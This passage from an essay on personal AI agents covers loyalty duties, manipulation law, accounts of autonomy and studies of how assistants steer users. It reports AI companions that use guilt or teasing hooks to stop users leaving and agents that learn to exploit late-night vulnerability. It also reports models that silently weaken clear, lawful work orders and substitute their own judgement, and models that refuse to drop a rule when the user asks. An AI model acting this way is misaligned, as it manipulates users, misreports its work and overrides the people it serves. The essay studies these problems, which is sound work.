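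Balkin replied that directors do not wrong their shareholders by obeying the law. A statute requiring loyalty to users would bind the company just as a law against pollution does. This seems right, so the conflict of duties is mainly an objection to loyalty that companies adopt voluntarily. The worry about vagueness is harder to answer. If a duty of loyalty forbids any ranking that benefits the provider, Meta could hardly charge its fee. If the duty requires only disclosure, a line about "partners" at the bottom of the brief might be enough, and the lecturer would still pay $20 too much.

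A narrower duty would be easier to test. An auditor could give the agent the same mail and the same request twice, once with a fee at stake and once without, and require that the two briefs differ only by chance. Wang and colleagues used such paired trials. The test would catch the cello ranking but not a daily brief that exists mostly to keep the user subscribed, because no single item in that brief has a fee attached.

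*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* proposes to change who controls the agent instead. It recommends wide access to computing power and to models that the big platforms don't own, common technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors. A user could then move to an agent whose maker earns nothing from her purchases. This comes closer to the measures Khan and Pozen favoured. Somebody would still have to pay for the computing, however, and outside senders could try to influence that agent too.

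### The law in force

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A brief that concealed a cheap loan and pushed an indebted user into a ruinous one could meet all three conditions. The overpriced cello would almost certainly not cause enough harm. The Act's preamble recognizes harm that builds up over time, so thousands of dollars in small overcharges might count if someone could prove them. It also states that ordinary commercial practices that comply with other laws are not manipulative in themselves.

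Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act probably doesn't cover an agent's private brief to its user. The article forbids online platforms to design their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It mentions giving some choices more prominence and asking repeatedly for a choice the user has already made, both of which an agent could easily do. But the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information and disseminates it to the public at a user's request, and a private brief goes to one person. The article could apply to a social network that pressured its members into setting up an agent.

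General consumer law covers more of the problem. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders to hide the commercial purpose of a practice when doing so is likely to change what an average consumer decides to buy. An undisclosed paid place in the brief would very likely break this rule. The directive also bans paid rankings without clear disclosure, but only in results "in response to a consumer's online search query". That ban could well apply if the lecturer asks for a cello, but if the agent brings up cellos unasked, a regulator would have to rely on the general rule. Neither rule helps much when the agent puts a fee-earning task above one that earns nothing, because there is no paid advertisement to disclose.

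The Digital Fairness Act is meant to fill some of these gaps. The European Commission held a public consultation in 2025 on manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalisation. It scheduled its proposal for the end of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on a text before the act could bind any provider. A rule on addictive features might be the first to cover a brief designed mainly to bring people back.

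In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. The commission treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. This gives the providers' promises some legal force. The commission could sue Meta or OpenAI for breaking theirs, for example if Meta passed Muse conversations to its ad systems or OpenAI let advertisers influence answers. It could also act against a provider whose agent presented a paid recommendation as impartial.

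A practice is unfair under the same law if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Small losses to millions of people can add up to a substantial injury, so the cello fee is easier to challenge under this test than under the AI Act. The commission would still have to show that the fee changed the ranking, which would require the provider's internal records or a paired test. A provider that promised nothing about its ranking, disclosed its fees and simply sent too many briefs would probably be safe.

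## When does steering attention undermine a user's autonomy?

An agent that earns nothing from its user's choices and remembers everything she has told it could still get her to work in a way she would resent. Suppose the lecturer's agent has learned that she agrees to almost anything late at night. If it brings up the chapter then, she may well write more pages, which is what she wants on reflection, but she could still object to the method. Whether she would be right to object depends on what autonomy requires and what makes an influence manipulative, and philosophers disagree about both.

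### Two accounts of autonomy

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. The lecturer wants to answer her mail and she also wants to write. If she wants to act on her desire to write, and does, she acts of her own free will in Frankfurt's sense. If she answers her mail again instead, she resembles an addict who takes a drug while wishing not to act on the craving.

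On Frankfurt's account, an agent that hides a user's inbox until noon at her request can make her more autonomous, even though it restricts her. But autonomy on this account depends on how her desires fit together, not on where they came from. If she came to want to be someone who clears lists through months of reading the agent's tidy briefs, as in value capture, she could clear them every day and still pass Frankfurt's test. Critics have long raised this kind of objection, and it is serious for a system that can influence what its user endorses.

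Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), described an autonomous person as part author of her own life. Autonomy in this sense requires the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation by others. Raz imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food, who can choose when to eat and sleep but can't choose anything that matters. A brief with five clerical tasks offers a similar kind of choice. The lecturer can close the app, but if the brief is the only place where she considers what to do with her day, its contents matter a good deal.

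Raz also explained how someone can lose autonomy while keeping all her options. He wrote that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018, revised March 2026). So a provider can't show that its agent respects a user's autonomy just by pointing out that it never removed anything from the inbox.

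### Four messages and three accounts of manipulation

Four invented messages show where accounts of manipulation differ. All of them come from the lecturer's agent, three weeks before her chapter is due.

- The plain reminder arrives at nine in the morning and reads "Your chapter is due in three weeks."
- The late-night reminder has the same words. The agent sends it at eleven at night, an hour after a journal has rejected her article, because she accepts more suggestions when she is low.
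- The alarming warning reads "Miss this date and your publisher can cancel your book." Her contract does allow that, but this publisher hasn't cancelled a book for lateness in years.
- The silent omission is a brief without the cello. She has told the agent that she wants to play again and has reserved a place in the brief for such things. The agent rates the hobby as a waste of time, fills the place with something else and doesn't tell her.

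Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this version of the view especially influential. On their account, manipulators usually exploit weaknesses, and the better they know a particular person's, the more we should worry. Nobody can keep track of everything that affects her decisions, so people rely on assumptions that usually hold. The lecturer assumes that her agent wrote at eleven because something came up at eleven, and that the brief contains what she asked for. The late-night reminder and the silent omission each exploit one of these assumptions. The alarming warning probably doesn't, since she can see that it is meant to frighten her and can discount it, as smokers can with the pictures on a cigarette packet.

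This view excludes nagging and guilt trips, which are hard to miss but which most people would call manipulative. Susser and colleagues accept that consequence because someone who knows she is being pressed can weigh the pressure like any other consideration, so the decision remains hers. Other philosophers think that open pressure short of coercion is sometimes manipulative. If the agent sent the plain reminder eight times a day, they could object to it as manipulation, while Susser and colleagues could object only on other grounds.

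On another group of accounts, manipulation bypasses or corrupts a person's reasoning. Taken literally, bypassing covers hypnosis and the popular idea of subliminal advertising but none of the four messages, while corruption covers more cases. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. For example, beliefs should be true and emotions should suit the situation. He argued that a manipulator tries to make another person fall short of these ideals. Noggle also included attention, which falls short when someone focuses too much on things that matter less to the choice at hand.

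By this standard, the alarming warning is manipulative if the fear it causes is out of proportion to the risk. If the publisher had cancelled three books last year, the same warning would be good advice. The late-night reminder fails for another reason. Michael Cholbi has observed that people whose resistance has worn down may form intentions that don't reflect their considered values, and a promise made at eleven at night after a rejection could easily be such an intention.

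This group disagrees about the silent omission because its members use different standards for what deserves the lecturer's attention. In Noggle's 1996 version, influence is manipulative only if the influencer regards the result as faulty. An agent that rates the cello as a waste of time would be improving her attention by its own standard, so it wouldn't be manipulating her. Jason Hanna and others use an objective standard, under which the agent manipulates her if the cello really is relevant to how she spends her Thursday. The influencer's standard has the odd result that the more consistently a provider trained its agent to rate hobbies low, the less the agent's omissions would count as manipulation.

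According to Michael Klenk, a manipulator chooses a method of influence without caring whether it reveals to the other person any reasons for doing what the manipulator wants. Klenk used to call this carelessness, but explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word misled readers because it suggested laziness, and manipulators often plan with great care. One of Klenk's examples is a person who shares fake news to show which group they belong to. They pick the story for its effect and give no thought to whether it informs anybody.

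To apply this account, we need to know why the agent chose each message. It chose the late hour because the lecturer gives in then, which has nothing to do with her reasons for writing. It may have omitted the cello for her own good, but it gave her no information with which to judge that herself. The alarming warning is acceptable if the agent chose those words as the clearest way to convey a real risk, and manipulative if it chose them because frightened people reply. Even the plain reminder could be manipulative if a provider tested twenty wordings and kept this one only because the most users tapped on it, since that choice ignored their reasons. Two identical messages could therefore differ in whether they manipulate. This makes it hard to judge a single message, but the account is still useful for judging how a provider trains its agent.

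| Message | Hidden influence | Corrupted reasoning | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reminder | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative, unless the agent chose it only for the response |
| Late-night reminder | Manipulative, if somebody intended it | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Alarming warning | Probably not | Manipulative if the fear is out of proportion | Depends on why the agent chose the wording |
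| Silent omission | Manipulative, if somebody intended it | Depends on whose standard of relevance applies | Manipulative |

The condition about intention matters a great deal for software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lecturer accepts 20% of suggestions in the morning, 25% in the afternoon and 40% late in the evening after bad news. An agent that learns from acceptance will shift its suggestions to the bad evenings, even though no engineer decided to exploit her disappointment or programmed the agent to do so. Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* warns that generative AI increases this risk of "unwitting manipulation".

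Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires someone who intends the influence to be hidden, so strictly speaking nobody has manipulated the user. They also define a broader category, manipulative practices, as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Training an agent on acceptance alone could well be one. Klenk's account supports the same conclusion more directly, because such a system does not take the user's reasons into account.

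The legal scholar Cass Sunstein earlier proposed that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection, which leaves open how much engagement is sufficient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein doubts in his 2025 book on manipulation that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept. He proposes a legal right against manipulation, which would need only an approximate definition that identifies the forms governments ought to regulate. He applies this right to artificial intelligence and to "sludge", the practice of deliberately making an action harder than it needs to be. An agent that put its list of omitted items behind four menus would be an example of sludge. A regulator taking this approach could start with practices like the late-night reminder, which is objectionable under nearly every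 account, and leave alarming but true warnings until later.

### Manipulation for the user's own good

Few philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms someone, so few would consider the late-night reminder acceptable just because it works and the lecturer is glad when the chapter is finished. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend seems justified on balance, and the manipulation supports a choice the woman made for herself. But an honest way of helping her would have been better, which suggests that the manipulation still counted against what the friend did.

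The friend may have had no honest method that worked, but the agent nearly always has one. It could send the same reminder at nine in the morning, or tell the lecturer that she accepts more suggestions late at night and ask whether she wants them then. If she says yes, the reason for the late-night timing is no longer hidden, and Frankfurt would probably see the reminder as one of her own tools for managing her inbox.

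Shlomo Cohen (2025) argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, because people constantly use it to put each other at ease and avoid friction. An agent that reports a colleague's curt message in kinder words does something similar, and may save the lecturer an unpleasant morning. But if the colleague is angry about something the lecturer ought to fix, she needs to know about the anger.

### If something has to come first

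Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea of the nudge, argued that people who arrange choices can't avoid influencing them. A cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level, and a doctor who gives both the survival and death rates of an operation has to give one first. Similarly, some item has to come first in the lecturer's brief. Even a random order would influence what she did that morning, though without any purpose. So steering alone can't be an objection to an agent.

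Even if some influence on people's attention is inevitable, not every way of steering it is acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who can't help bumping into people in a packed subway car on his way to a job interview. That doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. In *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch made a related argument about nudges. They argued that even if some influence is inevitable, systematically exploiting flaws in how people decide reduces their control over their own deliberation. Persuading people with reasons leaves them in control.

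The defence also covers less than it seems to. A brief needs an order, but none of its sentences need to be alarming, and the agent didn't have to send anything at eleven at night. It does have to leave most things out, but it could say what it omitted in a last line such as "Not included today: cello, library books", which takes two seconds to read. So the defence justifies putting the chapter above the travel claim, but it does little to justify the three questionable messages.

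In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung gave a further reason for caution. She used the word "hypernudge" for steering that adapts to each person and keeps changing as that person responds, using what the system has learned from everyone else. A cafeteria's layout, by contrast, is the same for everybody and lasts long enough for people to get to know it, compare notes and complain. The lecturer can't compare her brief with a colleague's and notice that only hers leaves out hobbies. By the time she has learned to ignore messages at eleven, the agent may have found that Sunday afternoons work better. This kind of change can affect what people do. HabitLab's users, who wanted its interventions, spent less time on distracting sites when it kept varying them.

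Personalisation weakens the defence in another way. A cafeteria manager can't ask every diner where to put the fruit, but a personal agent has only one user and can ask her. Somebody has to choose the order, but the agent can let her do it. If she decides that her own projects come before other people's requests until noon, the brief will still steer her, but in a direction she chose. Thaler and Sunstein could fairly answer that most people never touch such settings, as experience with feed controls suggests, so the provider still has to choose a default for them.

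### Apps that resist a goodbye

Most of the evidence on manipulation by AI comes from products other than personal agents. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied apps that offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. In conversation logs from three chatbots, 11% to 23% of conversations included a goodbye, and people who had chatted for longer were more likely to say one. A company that wants to keep its users could therefore use the goodbye as a signal that someone is about to leave.

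The researchers then had GPT-4o play a user of six popular apps, 200 times per app. Each time, it said goodbye after four exchanges, and two people classified the app's reply. Across the five ordinary commercial apps, 37.4% of replies used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pull to keep the user there. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had no such replies, so providers can evidently choose not to pressure users to stay.

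To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six randomly assigned replies, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| The companion's reply | Average seconds spent after it | Average messages sent after it |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 | 0.2 |
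| Says it needs the user and begs them not to go | 42 | 0.9 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |

Curiosity accounted for much of the hint's effect, while anger led people to send more messages without keeping them in the conversation much longer. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had answered a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of these, the person repeated that they were leaving, often politely.

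The setting was artificial, since participants said goodbye when the researchers told them to, to a companion they had only just met. But the results still challenge the view that manipulation must be hidden. A companion that begs a user to stay isn't hiding anything, so on that view it is only giving the user bad reasons. Accounts that define manipulation by pressure or unsuitable emotions fit the case better, because the companion makes the user feel guilty about leaving even though it loses nothing.

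People stayed longest when the companion hinted that it had one more thing to say. Only 4% of those who wrote back after the hint reacted negatively, compared with 33% when the companion pretended to grab their arm. In another experiment, manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to quit the app, especially when the wording was needy or coercive. So a company that dropped whatever its users complained about could easily end up keeping the hint.

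Personal agents have less need to keep a user from ending a conversation, because they can write again in the morning. But a brief could easily end with "I also noticed something odd in your contract. Want to hear it?" when the agent can just say what it noticed.

### Losing judgement without being manipulated

A person can also willingly hand over her judgement to an AI that uses no tricks. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using language models to classify the conversations so as to protect users' privacy. They count someone as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements aren't her own, or her actions don't fit her values. It is rarely possible to tell from a chat what a person really values, so they mostly measured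 the potential for disempowerment, for example whether a user left a decision involving her values to the AI.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software development.

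In many of these conversations, users asked what to say to a partner or a relative, received a complete script and apparently sent it word for word. Some came back regretting it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.018% of conversations that a user had acted against their own values. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret a message don't necessarily return to tell the chatbot. Accounts of manipulation don't explain much about these cases, because the users asked openly and the AI gave them what they asked for.

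Ratings would not have revealed the problem either, because users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval was well below average only when someone had visibly acted or made a judgment against their own values. A provider that trains its agent on immediate ratings will therefore mostly reward it for writing the finished script. Among rated conversations, the potential for disempowerment also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may partly reflect changes in who leaves ratings.

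These users had gone to Claude for advice, whereas a proactive agent can offer the lecturer a draft condolence note to a colleague before she has thought about what she wants to say. The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it can't show the effects of accepting such drafts for a year.

Losing a skill doesn't always reduce a person's autonomy. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who use GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. In their view, losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needed it to see her situation accurately, judge what matters to her or act on that judgement. By that standard, forgetting how to file travel receipts isn't disempowering. Deciding which of sixty messages to spend a morning on is harder to classify, because it is partly clerical work and partly daily practice in working out what she cares about, and an agent that does the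 whole job takes over both.

Some evidence suggests that people think less critically when they trust AI more. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar et al., 2025) surveyed knowledge workers about tasks they had done with generative AI. Those more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those more confident in their own abilities reported more. The survey relied on self-reports from one point in time, so it can't establish whether relying on AI weakened people's judgement or whether they sensibly saved their effort for tasks where the AI was likely to be wrong.

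Some AI models encourage people to think for themselves much more than others do. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour, with 500 simulated requests for each. Another model, o3, scored every answer by deducting points for particular faults. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Respects the user's unusual values | 42.1 |
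| Corrects misinformation | 39.6 |
| Leaves important decisions to the user | 39.2 |
| Helps the user learn instead of giving the answer | 33.5 |
| Keeps social boundaries | 33.0 |
| Asks clarifying questions | 24.2 |

The test of unusual values is the closest to the example of the lecturer's cello. A simulated user cares a great deal about something odd, such as palindromes, and must choose between that and an ordinary benefit, such as money. The assistant loses points if it steers the user towards the ordinary benefit. Anthropic's models, which had the best results overall, did worst on this test with an average of 25.1, while Meta's did best with 56.2. The order was nearly reversed on leaving important decisions to the user, where Anthropic's models scored 59.5 and Meta's 30.3. Evidently, a company can train a model to leave decisions to the user without training it to respect what she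 values.

Sturgeon and colleagues don't want anyone to treat these scores as a target, and people disagree about what good behaviour looks like. When 468 people judged a sample of the answers, they agreed with one another less than o3 agreed with their average. Each test also used only a single request. Several generations of models have since replaced the newest ones tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Newer versions don't necessarily do better. The Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 on keeping social boundaries, but the first Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24.

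### The case for handing it over

Nobody thinks a minister is less autonomous for having a private secretary who opens the mail. Every minute the lecturer spends sorting messages is one she can't spend on her students, her book or the cello, and an agent that saves her forty minutes a day gives her more than three hours a week for them. She gains autonomy by Frankfurt's standard if she uses that time to act on the desires she wants to be moved by. She also gains autonomy by Raz's standard, because an option she never has time for isn't worth much to her.

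*Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people can delegate routine tasks almost completely if mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. Health, learning and high-stakes decisions may call for explanation, consent or another person's help. Sorting newsletters is clearly routine. Leaving a hobby out of the day's priorities looks routine too, and doing it once does almost no harm, but if the agent does it every morning, the user can go a year without the hobby.

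Delegation may help most the people who find it hardest to plan. Some users whom Sharma's study classed as severely dependent on AI made remarks like "my brain cannot hold structure alone." Some of these people were in acute distress, and asking a chatbot whether to shower or eat first is worrying. But someone with a condition that makes planning difficult may need outside structure to act on her own values at all, just as a short-sighted person needs glasses to read. Raz's account supports this, since it counts the ability to carry out plans as part of autonomy. There is little direct evidence either way, but the Kenyan trial of an AI adviser is a warning, because the business owners who had been struggling did worse with it.

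M. G. Siegler's experience shows both what people gain from delegation and what they can no longer see. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) describes clearing the inbox every day for years by postponing messages, which probably took more time than answering them. Now three AI agents, Muse, dots and Duet, each send Siegler a morning summary of the inbox. Siegler also had Muse build a page that lists which emails need an answer and by when, and Muse added the replies Siegler was still waiting for without being explicitly told to. At first Siegler kept checking the inbox too, but after a few months felt comfortable leaving it to the agents.

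Siegler still rejects every reply the agents draft, wanting to know what goes out under Siegler's name and what commitments it might make. That is sensible, given the regretted messages in Sharma's study. But a message that an agent wrongly leaves out is harder to notice than a bad draft, which the user can read. Someone who no longer checks the inbox will usually learn of the omission only if the sender complains. Siegler jokes that "my AI agent didn't flag this for me" will become a common excuse. Siegler gets some protection from running three agents at once, since one may mention what another has dropped, but most people will have only one.

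## How should an agent defer to its user?

Siegler's agents write replies, but Siegler decides whether to send them. An agent shows *deference* when it follows its user's decision even though it disagrees. Each question it asks the user takes up attention that it was supposed to save. Deference is also complicated when the user decides one thing in March and the opposite in June.

### What a question is worth

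Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out why a machine would have reason to leave a person in charge. In their game, a robot has a plan but doesn't know whether a person would want it. The robot can carry out the plan, drop it, or announce it and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it continue or switches it off. Let *U* be what the plan is worth to the person, with zero for doing nothing. A person who judges correctly lets the good plans through and stops the bad ones, so

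value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)]

value of deciding alone = max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over everything the robot considers possible. The first value is never lower than the second.

Suppose the lecturer's agent could clear her afternoon of meetings so that she can write. There is a 60% chance that she wants this, in which case it is worth +10 to her, and a 40% chance that she was counting on one of the meetings, in which case it is worth −20. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent asks and she always judges correctly, she agrees only when clearing the afternoon would help her, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

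People also misjudge their own afternoons. If she gives the wrong answer at rate *e*, whichever answer is right, then

value of asking = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

This is above zero as long as *e* is below 0.43. So if the question does no harm, the agent should ask even someone whose answers are only a little better than coin tosses. If the question loses her one point by breaking her concentration, the limit falls to 0.36.

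| Chance that she wants it | Act unasked | Ask a user who is always right | Ask a user who errs 10% of the time, at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 6.9 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.45 |

When the agent is 90% sure, acting is slightly better than asking a fallible user. An agent gains from deferring only when it is uncertain about what the person wants, so overconfidence is dangerous. If a wrong guess in the lecturer's profile makes the agent 95% sure when the real chance is 60%, it will clear her afternoon without asking, and she will lose two points on average each time.

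### Orders the user would take back

*Should Robots be Obedient?*, a 2017 paper by Smitha Milli and three of the same computer scientists, argues against always deferring. People sometimes give orders that go against their own preferences. The paper proves that in such cases, a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders and acts on those preferences can do better than one that follows every order.

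Suppose that after months of watching the lecturer, her agent is 95% sure that she wants Thursday mornings free for the book. She then tells it to accept a meeting on Thursday at ten. If one in ten of her orders is a mistake, the chance that this one is a mistake is

0.95 × 0.1 ÷ (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.68

On these figures, the agent would serve her better by declining the meeting. But this depends heavily on the 95% figure. If the agent should have been only 70% sure, the chance of a mistake is 21%, and it should do as she says.

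Milli and colleagues also found that robots disobey too often when their model of a person leaves out something the person cares about. For example, the lecturer's agent might mistake a sensible order for a lapse because it doesn't know that Thursday's meeting will decide whether a friend keeps her job. The researchers concluded that robots should use some judgement about when to obey but err on the side of obedience. A personal agent can also tell the user what seems wrong, rather than simply obeying or disobeying.

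Some current models change what the user asked for without saying so. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful work orders, such as drafting payment terms that had already been negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5, the model behind Duet, silently weakened or altered 42.8% of them. Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 29.7% of cases, and the other 13 models in 5.8% between them. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude models' changes, the model replied in about three-quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgement.

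These orders were business documents, so the rates may differ for a morning brief. But the lecturer can check a draft contract against what she asked for, and she has much less to check against if her agent quietly moves her book down the list.

### A request that goes against an earlier goal

In March the lecturer tells her agent to keep her out of new committee work until she has finished the book. In June she tells it to accept a place on a hiring committee. The agent could accept, but then the March instruction would have no effect in the situation it was meant for. It could decline, but then she couldn't overrule it. Or it could remind her once of what she said in March and why, then do what she decides.

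An example with invented numbers shows how the reminder can be worthwhile. Suppose 70% of such requests are exceptions she intends, worth +4 to her, and 30% are lapses, worth −6. Following every request is then worth an average of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1. Refusing every request is worth 0, or less if it annoys her. If a reminder reduces the value of each request by 0.2 but stops half the lapses, the average rises to 2.8 − 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.7.

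But a reminder can also deter her from things she had good reason to do. If it stops 30% of the intended exceptions as well, its value falls to 0.86, and the agent should have complied at once. In Yang's experiment, people were much less likely to send a cancellation letter when the assistant first asked whether they wanted to hear its view. We don't know how many of them had been about to make a mistake. So the agent should keep the reminder neutral, for example: "In March you asked me to keep you off committees until the book was done. Shall I accept anyway?" It should not go on to argue for the book.

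OpenAI takes much the same position in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news article, describes a similar case from the revised version of 29 October 2026. A user who once asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The model would violate the Spec by simply ordering the cake, which ignores the earlier request, or by flatly refusing, which gives that request too much weight. It should ask whether this is an intended exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding.

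The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples are already settled by several principles, so readers learn little from them about difficult cases (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The cake example is fairly easy, since asking takes a second and the worst outcome is one unwanted dessert. The twentieth time this happens is harder, because the question has become nagging and the user has arguably changed the goal. A sensible rule would be to record each exception and, after three or four, ask once whether the goal still stands.

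Once the lecturer has confirmed her request, the agent should carry it out in full. If it wrote that she was "considering" joining the committee when she had asked it to accept, it would make the same mistake as Yang's models, which turned a founder's final decision into a delay.

### Commitments made in advance

A user may want her agent to hold her to a decision, not just remind her of it. The lecturer might ask her agent to refuse any committee invitation she tries to accept before August, much as Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his orders until they had passed the Sirens. Because she authorised the refusal herself, it is easier to justify than one the agent thought of. But she can't foresee everything that might happen before August, whereas Ulysses knew when the danger would end.

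Models often take such commitments literally. *The lighthouse* (EshAlora, 2026) describes an informal test in which 19 models were told to end every message with a fixed line and never to stop, even if the user later asked. EshAlora stepped out of a thirty-message story near its end and asked them to drop the rule. Thirteen refused, and Claude Opus 5 was among those that dropped it. The test is weak evidence because nearly every model was run only once and the rule was trivial. An agent that controls someone's calendar could do harm by being this literal if the user falls ill or has a good reason to change her mind.

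A delay avoids most of this. The lecturer could agree with her agent that a cancellation takes effect after 24 hours, much as people in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues had to wait until the next day to loosen their phone limits. An impulse at eleven at night will often have passed by morning, and if she has really changed her mind, she only has to wait a day. She would also need an exception for anything that can't wait, and the commitment should never cover her ability to switch the agent off. These terms are easiest to settle when she makes the commitment, when the agent can ask what it covers, when it ends and how she can cancel it.

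When a user cancels a goal, the agent has to remove it from its memory. *TEPA* (2026) tested agents on users whose preferences reversed. After a full reversal, an agent that only added new entries to its memory succeeded in 13.8% of cases, compared with 83.7% for an agent with no memory. The old entry still matched the subject of the request, so the agent kept retrieving it. TEPA's system, which withdraws outdated preferences, succeeded in 91% of cases across the whole test.

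### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company's models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. The revised Spec also cautions against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help her reflect, for instance before she sends an angry email. But it may not treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has already made.

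Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to think and behave, reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. Under the January 2026 version, Claude may voice concerns about how a user wants something done, but should respect the user's wishes and try to do it that way. It also says Claude should care about people's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. The table compares the two texts on the points that matter most for a personal agent.

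| | OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2026) | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Help the user reflect, then leave the decision to her | Voice concerns, then respect decisions within the user's own purview |
| Wellbeing | Encourage contact with other people where it fits the user's goals; don't replace relationships | Give weight to long-term flourishing as well as immediate wishes |
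| Reliance | If a request conflicts with a skill she wants to learn, explain this briefly and let her choose | Accept reliance that the user would endorse on reflection |
| Engagement | Don't optimise for immediate approval | Don't optimise for engagement; be engaging only as a trusted friend is |

The row on reliance shows a real difference between the Spec and the constitution. If the lecturer is learning German and asks for a letter in German, the Spec has the model ask whether she wants it written for her or wants to work on it together. The constitution leaves more to Claude's judgement of what she would endorse. That can spare her a question, but it fails if Claude judges badly. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as principles and rules for action, in contrast to the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

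According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's Model Spec says the model should carry over preferences and corrections from earlier conversations, but distinguish what the user said from what the model inferred. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that the model shouldn't take a side in an argument just because it thinks the user would like to hear that. Under the Spec, the model also needs explicit, specific permission before it burdens the user far more than the request implies, or affects other people more than social norms allow. An agent that resolved a scheduling conflict by moving six colleagues' meetings might well need that permission. Nobody could previously override this rule, but OpenAI now lets users do so.

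Neither company's models fully follow its guidance. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). AlShikh's results seem inconsistent with the constitution's instruction that Claude decline openly instead of quietly delivering something weaker. Most of this guidance also concerns requests, but users don't request the individual items in a morning brief, so they need controls that work before they ask for anything.

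### A list the user writes

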